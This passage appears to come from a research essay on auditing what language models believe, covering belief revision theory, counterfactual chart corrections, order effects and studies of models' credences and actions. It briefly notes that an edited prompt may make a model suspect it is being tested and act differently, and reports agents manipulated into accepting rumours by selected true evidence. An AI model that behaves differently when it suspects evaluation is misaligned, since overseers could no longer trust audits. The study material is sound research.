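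The models made poor use of this information. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that each model would have earned more in about 95 per cent of the repeated games if it had chosen the best action given the opponent's strategy, as read from the model's activations. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play, although acting on the information in its activations would have taken it nearly all the rest of the way. The models also earned less than they would have by choosing the best action given their own stated beliefs.

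The researchers call the information in the activations an "internal belief", but they define it as the most accurate information a probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it. When they pushed the activations towards a different opponent strategy in the repeated games, the model's play moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss 20B was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of what the probes found may therefore be information the model had but did not use.

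The gap between models' stated beliefs and their play is a bigger problem for anyone relying on stated credences, but several differences between the studies help to explain it. Smolin and Wilder asked their models to reason before every answer, while the prompt for the repeated games allowed only a single letter. Sobotka and colleagues also found that models favoured particular action letters, much as Mondal's models favoured option A, and such a habit can override a belief when the model cannot reason first. A kidney screening decision with a stated threshold also needs only one comparison, whereas choosing a good move in a game requires working out the expected payoff of each action.

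The studies also differ in that Smolin and Wilder measure whether behaviour is predictable from a credence, while Sobotka and colleagues measure whether it is the best response to one. A model that always requires a credence of 70 per cent before betting does well on the first measure and badly on the second. A good action also doesn't always require a belief. In Sobotka and colleagues' example of a repeated game, action B has a higher payoff than action A whatever the opponent does, so a model can play perfectly with no idea of the opponent's strategy.

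Model strength explains at least part of the remaining disagreement. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B appear in both studies, and neither is among the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested. Their evidence that strong models act on their stated credences is fairly convincing for single decisions with time to reason, but it does not cover long interactions, which they leave to future work. In the games, the models also became worse at updating their beliefs on new evidence as play went on, a problem that the Bayesian coherence coefficient measures.

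### Measuring both after a correction

A counterfactual audit therefore has to measure both what the model says and what it does, before and after the edit. In the hospital case, the auditor adds the allergy to the chart and, in separate conversations, asks how likely the patient is to react badly to amoxicillin and what the assistant would prescribe. The assistant may state a much higher risk than before but still prescribe amoxicillin. An auditor who asked only about the risk would then wrongly report that the correction had worked.

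The medical results suggest that the reverse can also happen, because a model's decisions sometimes depend on details of a case that don't affect its stated credence. Correcting a patient's chart might therefore change what the model prescribes but not the risk it states. An auditor who looked only at the model's statements would then wrongly conclude that it had ignored the correction.

A model's credence can move without crossing the point at which its decision changes, so an unchanged action is not always a sign of trouble. Suppose that a correction raises a patient's risk of kidney disease from 15 to 25 per cent, and the hospital screens everyone above 10 per cent. The model should recommend screening both times. To check whether its credence has moved, the auditor can borrow a method from Smolin and Wilder and ask for the decision at several thresholds. A model that acts on its credence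 should now recommend screening at a threshold of 20 per cent, which it did not do before the correction, and its answers at 10 and 33 per cent should stay the same.

The auditor can also use ordinary charts to learn how the model's decisions vary with its stated credence, then check whether its decisions on the corrected charts follow the same pattern. If the stated risk rises to 90 per cent but the model still prescribes as it usually does at 5 per cent, the correction has changed the risk it states but not how it prescribes. If it prescribes more cautiously than it usually does at the risk it now states, the edit may have had some effect besides supplying a fact, such as making the model suspect that it is being tested.

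## What "would believe if" can mean

Correcting a chart and asking the assistant again answers one question about what it would believe, but "would believe if" can refer to at least three others. A consistent, well-informed model can give a different answer to each of the four. Suppose doctors have prescribed a painkiller widely for twenty years. The model believes that the drug is safe, regulators test drugs carefully, and side effects reach the medical literature once doctors notice them. Let E be the claim that the painkiller slowly damages the kidneys. An auditor asks the model, "If E is true, how do doctors use the drug?"

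- *Learning E.* The model reads a credible new bulletin that reports the damage. It should conclude that doctors prescribe the drug freely now but will soon stop.
- *Supposing E.* Someone asks the model to suppose, for the sake of argument, that the drug does damage the kidneys. There is no bulletin, and the model has never read of any damage. It should conclude that nobody has noticed and that doctors will carry on as before.
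- *Had E been the case.* Someone asks what would have happened if the drug had been toxic. Careful regulators would have caught the damage in trials, so doctors would never have prescribed it.
- *Training in a world where people knew E.* The developer would have trained the model on that world's textbooks, which might describe a useful drug that patients take with a yearly kidney test. The present model can only guess at this.

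Asking what a model would believe on learning a fact, what it would believe on supposing it, or what it thinks would have been the case if the fact were true are all questions about the current model. Asking what the model would believe if it had been trained on the fact is a question about a different model, with different parameters, which auditors can at best approximate by training the current model on the fact. Asking what a fully informed model would believe is harder still, because someone must first define full information, a problem that full-information theories in ethics also face.

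### Adding a fact to the stock of beliefs

Much of the theory starts from a 1929 footnote by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes. Ramsey wrote that when two people argue about "If p, then q?" and both are unsure whether p is true, they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue on that basis about q. They are fixing their degree of belief in q given p. He thought that for someone sure that p is false, the question means nothing except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses.

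Many audits fall under that exception. An assistant that reads "no known allergies" in a patient's chart may be almost certain that the patient has none. In 1968 Robert Stalnaker extended the Ramsey test to such cases. In his version, one adds p hypothetically, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires without giving up p, and then considers whether q is true. Philosophers disagree about which conditionals the test covers. *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* quotes Jonathan Bennett's flat denial that it holds for subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would have been.

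Adding p hypothetically also differs from learning it. David Lewis gives an example in a 1986 postscript to his paper *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*. He could sensibly say "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it", because an agency able to install a president could surely also control the news. Yet if Lewis learned that Reagan worked for the KGB, he would believe it. When people learn something, they also learn that they have found it out. Lewis thinks the difference rarely matters, but it could matter in an audit about secrets. If an auditor tells a model in its context that its developer secretly records every conversation, the model learns both that the recording happens and that someone has disclosed it.

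### Conditioning

The usual rule for learning is conditioning. On learning E, an agent sets its new credence in any proposition A to its old conditional credence,

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Suppose that a lamp has a switch that is up or down and a bulb that is good or dead. It is lit only if the switch is up and the bulb is good. A model that has no information about this particular lamp holds these credences:

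| | Bulb good | Bulb dead |
|---|---|---|
| Switch up | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Switch down | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Good bulbs are slightly more common where the switch is up, perhaps because people leave the switch down once a bulb has died. If the model learns that the switch is up, it discards the bottom row and rescales the top row to sum to 1. Its credence that the lamp is lit becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. Its credence that the bulb is good also rises, from 0.85 to 0.90.

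Corrections are often uncertain. If a smudged note leaves the model only 80 per cent sure that the switch is up, it can use Richard Jeffrey's version of the rule, which averages the two conditional credences, weighted by the probabilities that the switch is up or down. Its credence in a good bulb becomes 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88. Neither version works if the model was certain that the switch was down, because the formula for P(A | E) then divides by zero.

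An auditor might hope to get a conditional credence by asking how probable it is that "if the switch is up, the lamp is lit" is true. Lewis (1976), in the original *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proved that this cannot work in general. Suppose that the probability of "if A, then C" equalled P(C | A) for every coherent set of credences. Anyone who learned C would then be certain of the conditional, and anyone who learned that C was false would give it probability zero. Averaging over the two cases, its probability now must be

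1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C).

So P(C | A) would equal P(C), and learning A would never change anyone's credence in C, except in trivial cases. This is false for a fair die, where the probability of a six is one in six, but one in three given an even number. Lewis accepted that people assert an ordinary "if" sentence when the conditional probability is high, so the question may often work in practice. It is still safer to add A to the context and ask for the probability of C.

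### Imaging

Lewis proposed imaging as the rule that fits Stalnaker's "if". It works on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Imaging on A moves all the probability of each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true. Worlds where A is already true keep their probability.

The four cells of the lamp table can serve as worlds. If the closest switch-up world to each switch-down world is the one with the bulb in the same condition, the 0.40 for down-good moves to up-good and the 0.10 for down-dead moves to up-dead. Adding the 0.40 to the 0.45 already on up-good gives a credence of 0.85 that the lamp would be lit if the switch had been up. The credence that the bulb is good also stays at 0.85, because imagining the switch up doesn't change the bulb.

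Lewis counted both rules as minimal changes, in different senses. Conditioning preserves the probability ratios among the worlds that remain, here nine to one in favour of a good bulb. Imaging alters those ratios but moves each excluded world's probability only to the most similar world where A is true. Lewis also warned against taking Stalnaker's recipe to mean imagining what one would believe after learning A, because someone who really learned A should condition.

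*Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) says that many philosophers treat imaging as a theory of counterfactual belief because it gives an answer even when A is certainly false. However, the answer depends on which world counts as closest. Someone might reason that the switch would have been up only if the bulb had worked, and move the probability of down-dead to up-good as well. The credence in a lit lamp would then be 0.95. Lewis generally rejected such reasoning from effect back to cause, but the imaging rule doesn't exclude it.

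Imaging is also hard to extend to partial belief, which an auditor would need in order to ask what a model would believe if it were 30 per cent sure of E. The obvious method is to image once on E and once on its negation, then average the two results with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Eva and Hartmann show that this can make someone less confident in a conclusion by making them more confident in premises that entail it. For some starting credences, raising confidence in the premises from 20 to 30 per cent lowers confidence in the conclusion from 90 to 79 per cent. More flexible versions of imaging, which divide a world's probability among several close worlds, do not fix this. Jeffrey's rule avoids the problem, so it is the better guide to how a model should respond to a doubtful correction.

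### Revising and updating

AGM theory represents beliefs without probabilities, as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Its name comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published its postulates in 1985. The main ones concern what happens when a believer revises the set by a new sentence E:

- the new set contains E
- if E is compatible with the old beliefs, the believer keeps them all, adds E and draws the consequences
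- the new set is consistent, unless E contradicts itself
- logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision

This works even for a believer who was certain that E was false, but the postulates leave open which old beliefs to give up. Suppose the assistant believes that the chart is complete and that it lists no allergy, and a nurse then reports an allergy. The assistant must give up at least one of these beliefs. Logic does not settle which, so the assistant also needs a ranking of how plausible the alternatives are.

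Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that no one set of postulates suits every application. They use "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same, whereas "updating" brings beliefs up to date when the world has changed. In their example, as Aravanis (2021) recounts it, a believer knows that exactly one of a book and a magazine is on the floor, and then a robot puts the book there. Under AGM, this news is compatible with the old beliefs, so the believer keeps them and concludes that the magazine is not on the floor. But the magazine may have been on the floor already, and the robot has not moved it. Updating treats each possible starting point separately, so it leaves open where the magazine is.

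Updating in this sense is the non-probabilistic counterpart of imaging. In the lamp example, a model that learns "the switch is up" should have a credence of 0.90 that the lamp is lit. If it learns instead that a visitor has just pushed the switch up without looking at it or the lamp, its credence should be 0.85, because the visitor's action is no evidence about the bulb.

An auditor can therefore change the question by changing a few words of the edit. For example, a patient's chart might record an uneventful course of amoxicillin last year. Adding "allergic to penicillin since childhood" calls for revision, and the assistant should suspect that one of the two entries is wrong. Adding "has recently developed an allergy to penicillin" calls for updating, and last year's course gives the assistant no reason to doubt the new entry.

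In practice, the same news can both report a change and be evidence about what was already true. For example, a rash that appears after a dose of amoxicillin is a change in the patient, but it is also evidence that the patient was already allergic. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of updating rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. One limitation is that updating treats each possible starting point separately, so news of a change can never make one starting point more likely than another.

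### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step method makes explicit what stays fixed in a counterfactual: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, intervene to change one thing, and predict the result with the same background. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, use the equation y = βx + u, in which u stands for everything about a case that x leaves out. If β is 2, x was 3 and y was 7, then u must have been 1. If x had been 5 and u had stayed the same, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. Someone who skipped the first step and assumed that u had its average value of zero would have predicted 10.

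For the lamp, the background is the state of the bulb. If the model observes that the switch is down and the lamp is unlit, it cannot determine the bulb's state, because the lamp would be dark either way. It can still infer a probability of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 that the bulb is good. It then imagines the switch up and predicts a lit lamp with credence 0.80. The earlier figure of 0.85 was for a model without information about the switch's position. It is the average of 0.90, for the half of cases in which the switch was already up, and 0.80, for the half in which it was down.

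Miller and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on made-up sequences of this kind and found that the networks learned to carry out all three steps. Recurrent networks, an older type without attention, also learned the task, but a transformer without its attention layers did not. Transformers can therefore learn this kind of calculation, but these were small networks trained for the task, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an assistant does the same when someone asks about a patient.

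In the hospital audit, Pearl's steps describe what the auditor does to the assistant. The auditor keeps the parameters, the instructions and the rest of the chart, changes one line, and runs the model again. The assistant, however, should condition on the new line as evidence. It might infer that the patient has taken penicillin before, since people usually discover the allergy that way. An auditor who expected every other belief about the patient to stay fixed would wrongly count this inference as a side effect of the edit.

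The background of a particular answer also includes the random numbers that the software used to choose each token. Researchers can infer which random numbers are compatible with the original answer and reuse them to estimate what the same run would have produced with a corrected chart. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that this preserves the words but not their meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the random numbers makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious.

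Their alternative is to classify actions by meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and to carry over that classification instead of the token. They prove that these counterfactuals, averaged over the background randomness, match the ordinary distribution of responses to the changed prompt. An auditor who wants to know the model's belief, not what would have happened in one particular run, can therefore edit the prompt and sample new responses.

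### Six tests of a faithful counterfactual belief

A counterfactual belief state is faithful if the model treats E as it would if it had come to believe E in the ordinary way, from good evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to belief at a single moment, but the theories of belief change and the difference between supposing and believing give six tests of whether a correction has produced the right state.

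The model should accept the proposition, as AGM's first postulate requires. An assistant fails to do this if it dismisses the allergy line as a copying error because another page of the chart lists "no known allergies". That judgement may be sensible, but the auditor learns only how the assistant treats a disputed entry and still doesn't know what it would believe if it took the patient to be allergic.

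The model should also draw the consequences of the corrected information. An assistant fails this test if it reports the allergy when asked but includes co-amoxiclav, which contains amoxicillin, in a list of safe drugs. AGM's ideal believer draws every logical consequence, which no real system could do. It is fairer to expect only the consequences that the model can already draw when someone states the premises plainly. The auditor should therefore first check that the model knows what co-amoxiclav contains.

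Beliefs that E has no bearing on should not change. If the assistant gives a different age for the patient after reading about the allergy, something besides the new fact has affected its answer. But which beliefs count as unrelated depends on the question. Learning that the switch is up should make a model more confident that the bulb is good, but imagining someone moving the switch should not. An auditor has to decide which question they are asking before calling a change a side effect.

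The new belief should then yield to further evidence by the right amount. Suppose that the assistant has a credence of 0.95 in the allergy, and an allergy test comes back negative. If the test is negative for 10 per cent of allergic patients and 95 per cent of others, conditioning gives

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.67.

An assistant fails if its credence stays at 0.95 or drops to 0.05. A credence that doesn't move can be a sign that the model is only supposing E, because under Stalnaker's recipe the reasoner keeps the supposition whatever else has to change. How far models' credences actually move has to be measured.

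A model can also reason correctly from E without believing it, because it attributes E to the prompt or is playing a role. For example, an assistant might take the chart for a teaching exercise and write prescriptions suitable for an allergic patient, but reply, when asked whether the patient is allergic outside the exercise, that it has no reason to think so. Willer (2010), in *New surprises for the Ramsey test*, argues that supposing something is different from fully believing it. One of his examples is "If Sally is deceiving, I do not believe it", which makes sense even though nobody could sensibly believe both that Sally is deceiving and that they do not believe she is. A prompt that begins "suppose that" may therefore produce all the right inferences without producing the belief.

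Finally, the belief should guide action. An assistant may pass every test in conversation and then leave the allergy field blank when it fills in the pharmacy's order form. A state that affects only answers to questions does not meet the working definition of belief. The auditor should choose an action for which the allergy matters. Ordering an X-ray would be a poor test, because the assistant would rightly order the same one whether or not the patient had the allergy.

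A model that only supposes E can easily pass the tests of acceptance, consequences and unrelated beliefs. To find out whether the model believes E, an auditor also needs to run the harder tests of evidence, attribution and action.

### When the answer depends on the wording

A sceptic may doubt that there is any fact about what a model would believe, since what it appears to believe varies with the wording of the question. For example, an assistant may say that a patient is allergic to penicillin but also say that "the usual antibiotic" would be fine, even when the usual antibiotic is penicillin.

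One reply is to make the variation part of what the auditor measures. The auditor fixes the model, the edit and the sampling method, then lists wordings of the question about E and gives each wording w a weight π(w), with the weights summing to 1. The quantity

B = Σ π(w) · Pr(the model affirms E | w, the edit)

is then a definite number, even if nobody has measured it. Drawing wordings at random and running each several times gives an estimate, which the auditor can compare with the same quantity before the edit. The repeated runs also separate chance from the effect of wording. If the probability of affirming the allergy lies between 5 and 10 per cent under every wording before the edit and between 85 and 95 per cent afterwards, the sceptic's point makes little practical difference.

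This defence matters more for some models than for others. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tests, the wording affected Llama 4 Scout's stated risks far more than those of GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1.

The reply begins to fail when the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the assistant affirms the allergy 90 per cent of the time when the question is in clinical language and 30 per cent when it is casual. An auditor who weights the two styles equally reports 60 per cent, while one who expects nine questions in ten to be clinical reports 84 per cent. For predicting how the assistant will behave in a particular hospital, the right weights match how its staff write. But if the auditor wants to know what the assistant believes regardless of where it is used, there is no obvious way to choose the weights.

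The average can also be well defined without being a credence the model holds. A figure of 60 per cent could come from a model that is moderately confident under every wording, or from one that is nearly certain under some wordings and nearly certain of the opposite under others. The second model may have no single belief about the patient. Its bets and prescriptions would depend on the wording, so an auditor should report the split instead of the average.

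Even choosing the list of wordings takes judgement. "The patient says she is allergic" is weaker evidence of an allergy than "the patient is allergic", so the two are not interchangeable. Other rewordings add pressure or make the model suspect a test. The auditor also has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Pona and colleagues face this problem with their classes of action, where too few classes hide differences that matter and too many separate answers that differ only in phrasing.

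Sampling more wordings cannot show what a model would have believed if its developer had trained it in another world. In a postscript to his paper on causation, Lewis remarks that it is hard to say what would have happened without an entire economic depression, because so much would have been different and it is unclear what to hold fixed. It is much easier to say what would have happened without one event in it. Changing a single line in a chart is like removing one event, whereas changing twenty years of medical literature is closer to removing the depression. The painkiller might never have reached the market, or it might have stayed there with a yearly kidney test, and the present model's answers cannot establish which textbooks its counterpart would have been trained on.

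## What could count as complete information

When auditors are asked to correct one named error, they know what to change. If a patient's chart lists "no known allergies" and the patient is allergic to penicillin, an auditor replaces that line and leaves the rest alone, so two auditors would produce nearly the same chart. A request to "give the assistant all the facts" doesn't specify what to change or when to stop. Two careful auditors could add only true information and still produce charts that lead the assistant to choose different drugs.

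Auditors still have a reason to make the broader request, because they often don't know which gap in the model's information misled it, or whether any did. To make that request, they need to decide what would count as complete information.

### Three readings of "all the facts"

Read literally, complete information is every truth. No context could hold it, since there are infinitely many truths in arithmetic alone. A file of every truth would also have to include a true statement of what the model will answer after reading it, and if the model always contradicted such predictions, no such file could exist. A more practical problem is that the file would include the correct answer itself, such as "the right drug for this patient is doxycycline." A model that accepted the file would answer correctly whatever had gone wrong before, so the auditor would learn nothing about the original mistake.

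On a narrower reading, complete information includes only the truths relevant to the question. A fact F is relevant to a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if P(H | F, K) differs from P(H | K), so relevance depends on what the model already knows. Suppose one laboratory record reads "sample 17 tested positive for penicillin allergy" and another reads "sample 17 came from this patient". Either record alone may not change the model's credence that the patient is allergic, but together they nearly settle the question. An auditor who tested facts one at a time would discard both as irrelevant.

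Someone also has to judge which information is relevant, and it isn't clear that models are good at this. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models biological hypotheses and up to 16 experimental results, which experts had graded by relevance. The rank correlation between the experts' grades and the size of a model's belief changes was only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the area of biology, even for the model that agreed best with the experts. In the genetics cases, every model gave indirect evidence too much weight by the experts' standard.

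A third reading counts whatever information an ideal inquirer would have gathered. In the hospital, the inquirer takes a history, phones the family doctor, asks the pharmacy what the patient collected and orders an allergy test. This reading excludes truths that nobody could discover, but the word "ideal" doesn't specify how much the inquirer would gather. An inquirer with unlimited time would collect every discoverable truth, while one with ten minutes before the first dose would collect very little. This is still the most useful of the three readings, because medicine has standards for what a careful doctor should check, and those standards make it definite.

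### The informed self in theories of well-being

Philosophers met the same problem when defining what is good for a person. Full-information accounts hold that a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew all the facts. These accounts are about value rather than what anyone would believe, so their difficulties may or may not apply to an audit.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not benefit her, and what she would want if she knew better seems a safer guide to what would. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt all defended or elaborated views based on what a person would want if better informed, although Rosati (1995) notes that Brandt required only available information.

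Peter Railton gave the best-known version in 1986. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes his definition of a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. To show why the definition says "want himself to want", Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The informed self may want a hard problem to work on, but that has little to do with what makes the labourer's life go well. On Railton's account, the labourer's good is what his informed self would want him to want.

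Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) nonetheless judged the approach unworkable. One objection, which Rosati shares, is that a single mind may not be able to hold all the facts. To compare two lives properly, the informed self has to know what each is like from the inside. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, and anyone who could appreciate both might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

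The informed self could instead try the lives one after another, but then their order may matter. The essay *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the blogger gwern, distinguishes two kinds of judge. A "serial" judge remembers each life, so earlier lives can affect how it experiences later ones. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting the next, and may reach conflicting verdicts. Gwern also summarises Loeb's (1995) more empirical worries that learning enough could take many lifetimes and that judgements about what is good may keep changing as more information comes in.

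Rosati also objects that the informed self may be a different judge. It may have acquired an empathy that the actual person lacks, and that person could reply that this adviser is "not really her". Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations full information removes help shape people's capacity to value things at all. A comment on the LessWrong forum essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives a more worrying example. Someone addicted to heroin knows what it is like and thinks taking it is a great idea, but few people would take that as a reason to try it.

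These objections are not decisive. Norlin points out that Rosati never quite proves such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments do not rule out a theory that requires only what a person is capable of knowing. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, which no moral theory could provide.

### Which objections carry over to belief

David Enoch argued in 2005 that improving a judge makes sense when there is an independent truth for the judge to track. In his example, which Sobel discusses, charging a watch's battery makes it a better guide to the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Sobel replies that informing a person is useful even if her desires determine what is good for her, because she then responds to the options as they really are. This dispute hardly arises for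 belief, because facts such as whether the patient is allergic don't depend on the assistant. Better information therefore has an obvious purpose, and an auditor who knows the truth can check whether it helped.

The objection about one mind is much weaker here, because a person can believe that a patient had an allergic reaction without ever having had one. Capacity is still a limit. A context holds a finite number of tokens, and an assistant may overlook a line in a long chart that it would have used in a short one.

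The order in which an agent learns facts should matter less in theory than it does in practice. An agent that updates by conditioning ends with the credence P(H | A and B), whether it learned A or B first. No similar rule requires a person's tastes to be the same whichever life they tried first. An order effect in belief is therefore usually a fault in the believer, and auditors can look for it. Sobel describes careful ice cream tests that vary the order of the flavours, in case the taster's toothpaste spoils the first one. Auditors can vary the order of facts in the same way, but order sometimes carries information. For example, "The patient took amoxicillin. A rash appeared" suggests that the drug caused the rash, while the reverse order does not.

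A version of Rosati's point about a different judge applies here. An auditor who wants to explain this assistant's mistake learns little from a counterpart with a medical library in its context. The counterpart might choose another drug because of a textbook passage unrelated to the allergy or, if the file also described the audit, because it recognised a test. The more information the auditor adds, the less a changed answer reveals about the original error, which is a reason to prefer small corrections even where large ones are possible.

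Complete information might also fail to determine a single belief. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. Evidence can likewise leave more than one belief open, at least for current models. Smolin and Wilder found that one model, given the same case, reached different credences after different reasoning.

### Total evidence

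Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) set out the requirement of total evidence, under which a person applying probabilities to a real case should condition on all the evidence they have. Carl Hempel's work in the 1960s shows why this is needed. Most streptococcal infections clear up after penicillin, so a patient who takes it for one will probably recover. But if the strain is penicillin-resistant, the patient probably won't recover quickly. Both arguments can have true premises, yet they support opposite conclusions, so a doctor who knows the strain is resistant has to use that knowledge.

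An assistant that reads the allergy line and ignores it violates the requirement. But the requirement covers only the evidence someone has, so it does not define complete information. A doctor who has never heard of the resistant strain can meet it and still expect a quick cure.

It also does not guarantee that each added truth will help. Suppose that 2,000 patients report a penicillin allergy and half of them really have one (the figures are invented). The assistant then learns two more facts about one of the allergic patients.

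| What the assistant knows | Allergic patients who fit | Other patients who fit | Credence in the allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient reports an allergy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Also, a doctor prescribed amoxicillin last year and no one recorded a reaction | 50 | 300 | 0.14 |
| Also, the patient never collected the tablets | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |

The credence in the second row is 50 / (50 + 300), or about 0.14. The assistant has correctly conditioned on a true fact, the prescription, yet its credence has moved away from the truth. Learning that the tablets were not collected then raises the credence above its starting value, to 40 / (40 + 20), or about 0.67. An auditor who stopped at the second row would report that the assistant, once better informed, would probably consider amoxicillin safe.

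True facts help on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who conditions on free evidence can expect to decide at least as well as they would without it. In this example, learning whether each chart contains such a prescription lowers the average squared error of the credence across all 2,000 patients from 0.25 to about 0.22. But the credence moves away from the truth for 750 of them. These are the 50 allergic patients whose charts contain such a prescription and the 700 non-allergic patients whose charts don't. For the 700, it rises from 0.50 to about 0.58.

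The experiments with biological evidence fit this pattern. Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested grew more confident of the right answer, on average, as it saw more results. But one of their cases concerns whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells, which it does. The drug had lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in a line of skin cells. Seeing only the lung result, though it was true, would have given a model a worse basis for its answer than seeing neither result.

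### Order and composition in language models

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether presenting the same facts in a different order changes a model's belief. They placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine uninformative ones, and compared the model's stated probability when that result came first with the average for the later positions. In a separate test, they showed a model a supporting result, then an otherwise identical result with the effect reversed, and then both together. If the model weighs the two results independently, the change in belief from the pair should equal the sum of the two separate changes.

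The researchers measured both effects in decibans, a logarithmic unit for changes in odds. One deciban moves a credence from 50 to about 56 per cent. The models included the open-weight model Qwen3, three versions of it that they trained on this task, and two frontier models.

| Model | Effect of coming first | Discrepancy for opposing results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
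| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Trained Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Trained Qwen3, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Trained Qwen3, numerical output only | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |

The order effects are modest. The largest would move a credence of 50 per cent by only about six points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The discrepancies for opposing results are much larger in some models. Qwen3's was 7.54 decibans when it answered without reasoning, which would move a credence of 50 per cent to 85. The version with numerical output had the largest order effect even though it made the most accurate predictions in the study.

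The composition test is harder to interpret than the order test. The separate changes need to add up to the combined change only if the two results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Two identical experiments with opposite outcomes might reasonably make a reader trust both less. That probably doesn't explain a gap as large as Qwen3's, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

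An average near zero can also hide order effects that cancel out across cases. The test used ten short, neatly formatted items, only one of which carried much information. A patient's full record is longer and messier, so a good score on this test can't replace reordering that record.

### Selections of true items

A selection of evidence can mislead even when every item is true and the order makes no difference. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours about six public events. The agents read selected items that were each true, but none of which established the rumour. With 12 of the 14 models, agents accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time. Acceptance stayed above half when five agents voted, or when another model reviewed their reports along with the original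 items.

The agents tended to fill in a missing connection and then treat it as established. In one case, the items mentioned a siege at a café and a count of 13 people, and an agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. Adding more items sometimes strengthened the belief and sometimes weakened it.

These rates measure belief without adequate support. The items did not support the rumours, though some may have been true. This matters little to an auditor, since a model that believes a rumour without adequate support would presumably have believed a false one in the same way.

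Considering the total evidence partly protects the assistant against a slanted selection of facts. If the assistant knows that someone searched the records for reasons to doubt an allergy, that search is part of its evidence, and it should discount what the search found. In an audit, however, the assistant usually sees the facts but not how they were chosen. An auditor who adds every fact that bears on their own theory of the mistake can slant the file without meaning to.

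### Completeness relative to a question

An auditor can make a narrower claim that other people can check, instead of claiming that the information is complete. The auditor first states an exact question, because the question determines what the file must contain. For example, a file for answering "Which antibiotic should this patient have?" must include the patient's kidney function and other medicines, which a file for answering "Was this patient allergic to penicillin on admission?" can leave out.

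Next, the auditor declares the sources and a rule for selecting facts from them. The sources might be the hospital chart, the family doctor's notes, the pharmacy's records and the laboratory results up to the day of admission. The rule might include every entry that mentions a penicillin, a reaction to a medicine or an allergy test, whether it supports or contradicts an allergy. Fixing the rule before seeing the model's answers stops the auditor from adjusting it to get an expected result. The auditor must also decide whether to keep entries that state the answer outright. They belong in the file if the question is what the assistant would have prescribed, but not if the question is how well it reasons from indirect evidence.

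The auditor then checks that the answer is stable. Shuffling the entries, with their dates attached, should change the credence no more than repeating the same prompt does. How much variation is acceptable depends on the decision. If the hospital avoids penicillins whenever the risk of an allergy exceeds 0.05, a credence that ranges from 0.60 to 0.70 is stable enough, but one that ranges from 0.03 to 0.10 is not, because it crosses that threshold.

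Adding facts is a different kind of check, because a new fact may rightly change the answer. Unrelated entries from the same sources, such as the patient's meal choices, should not change it. If an entry from a new source changes the answer for a good reason, the declared sources were too few for the question, and the auditor should add that source and rerun the checks.

In the worked example, an assistant that knew about the prescription but not the uncollected tablets would keep its credence at 0.14 regardless of the shuffling or the number of meal choices. Only the pharmacy's records would overturn it. Auditors should therefore add facts from the sources that seem most likely to reverse the model's belief. Adding more copies of the model is a poor substitute, as Hu and colleagues found when their agents voted on the same selection.

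The auditor can then report, for instance, that when the assistant was given every entry about penicillin in these four sources up to Monday, its credence in the allergy was between 0.62 and 0.70 in every order tried. Another auditor can repeat the test, or dispute it by naming a source it left out.

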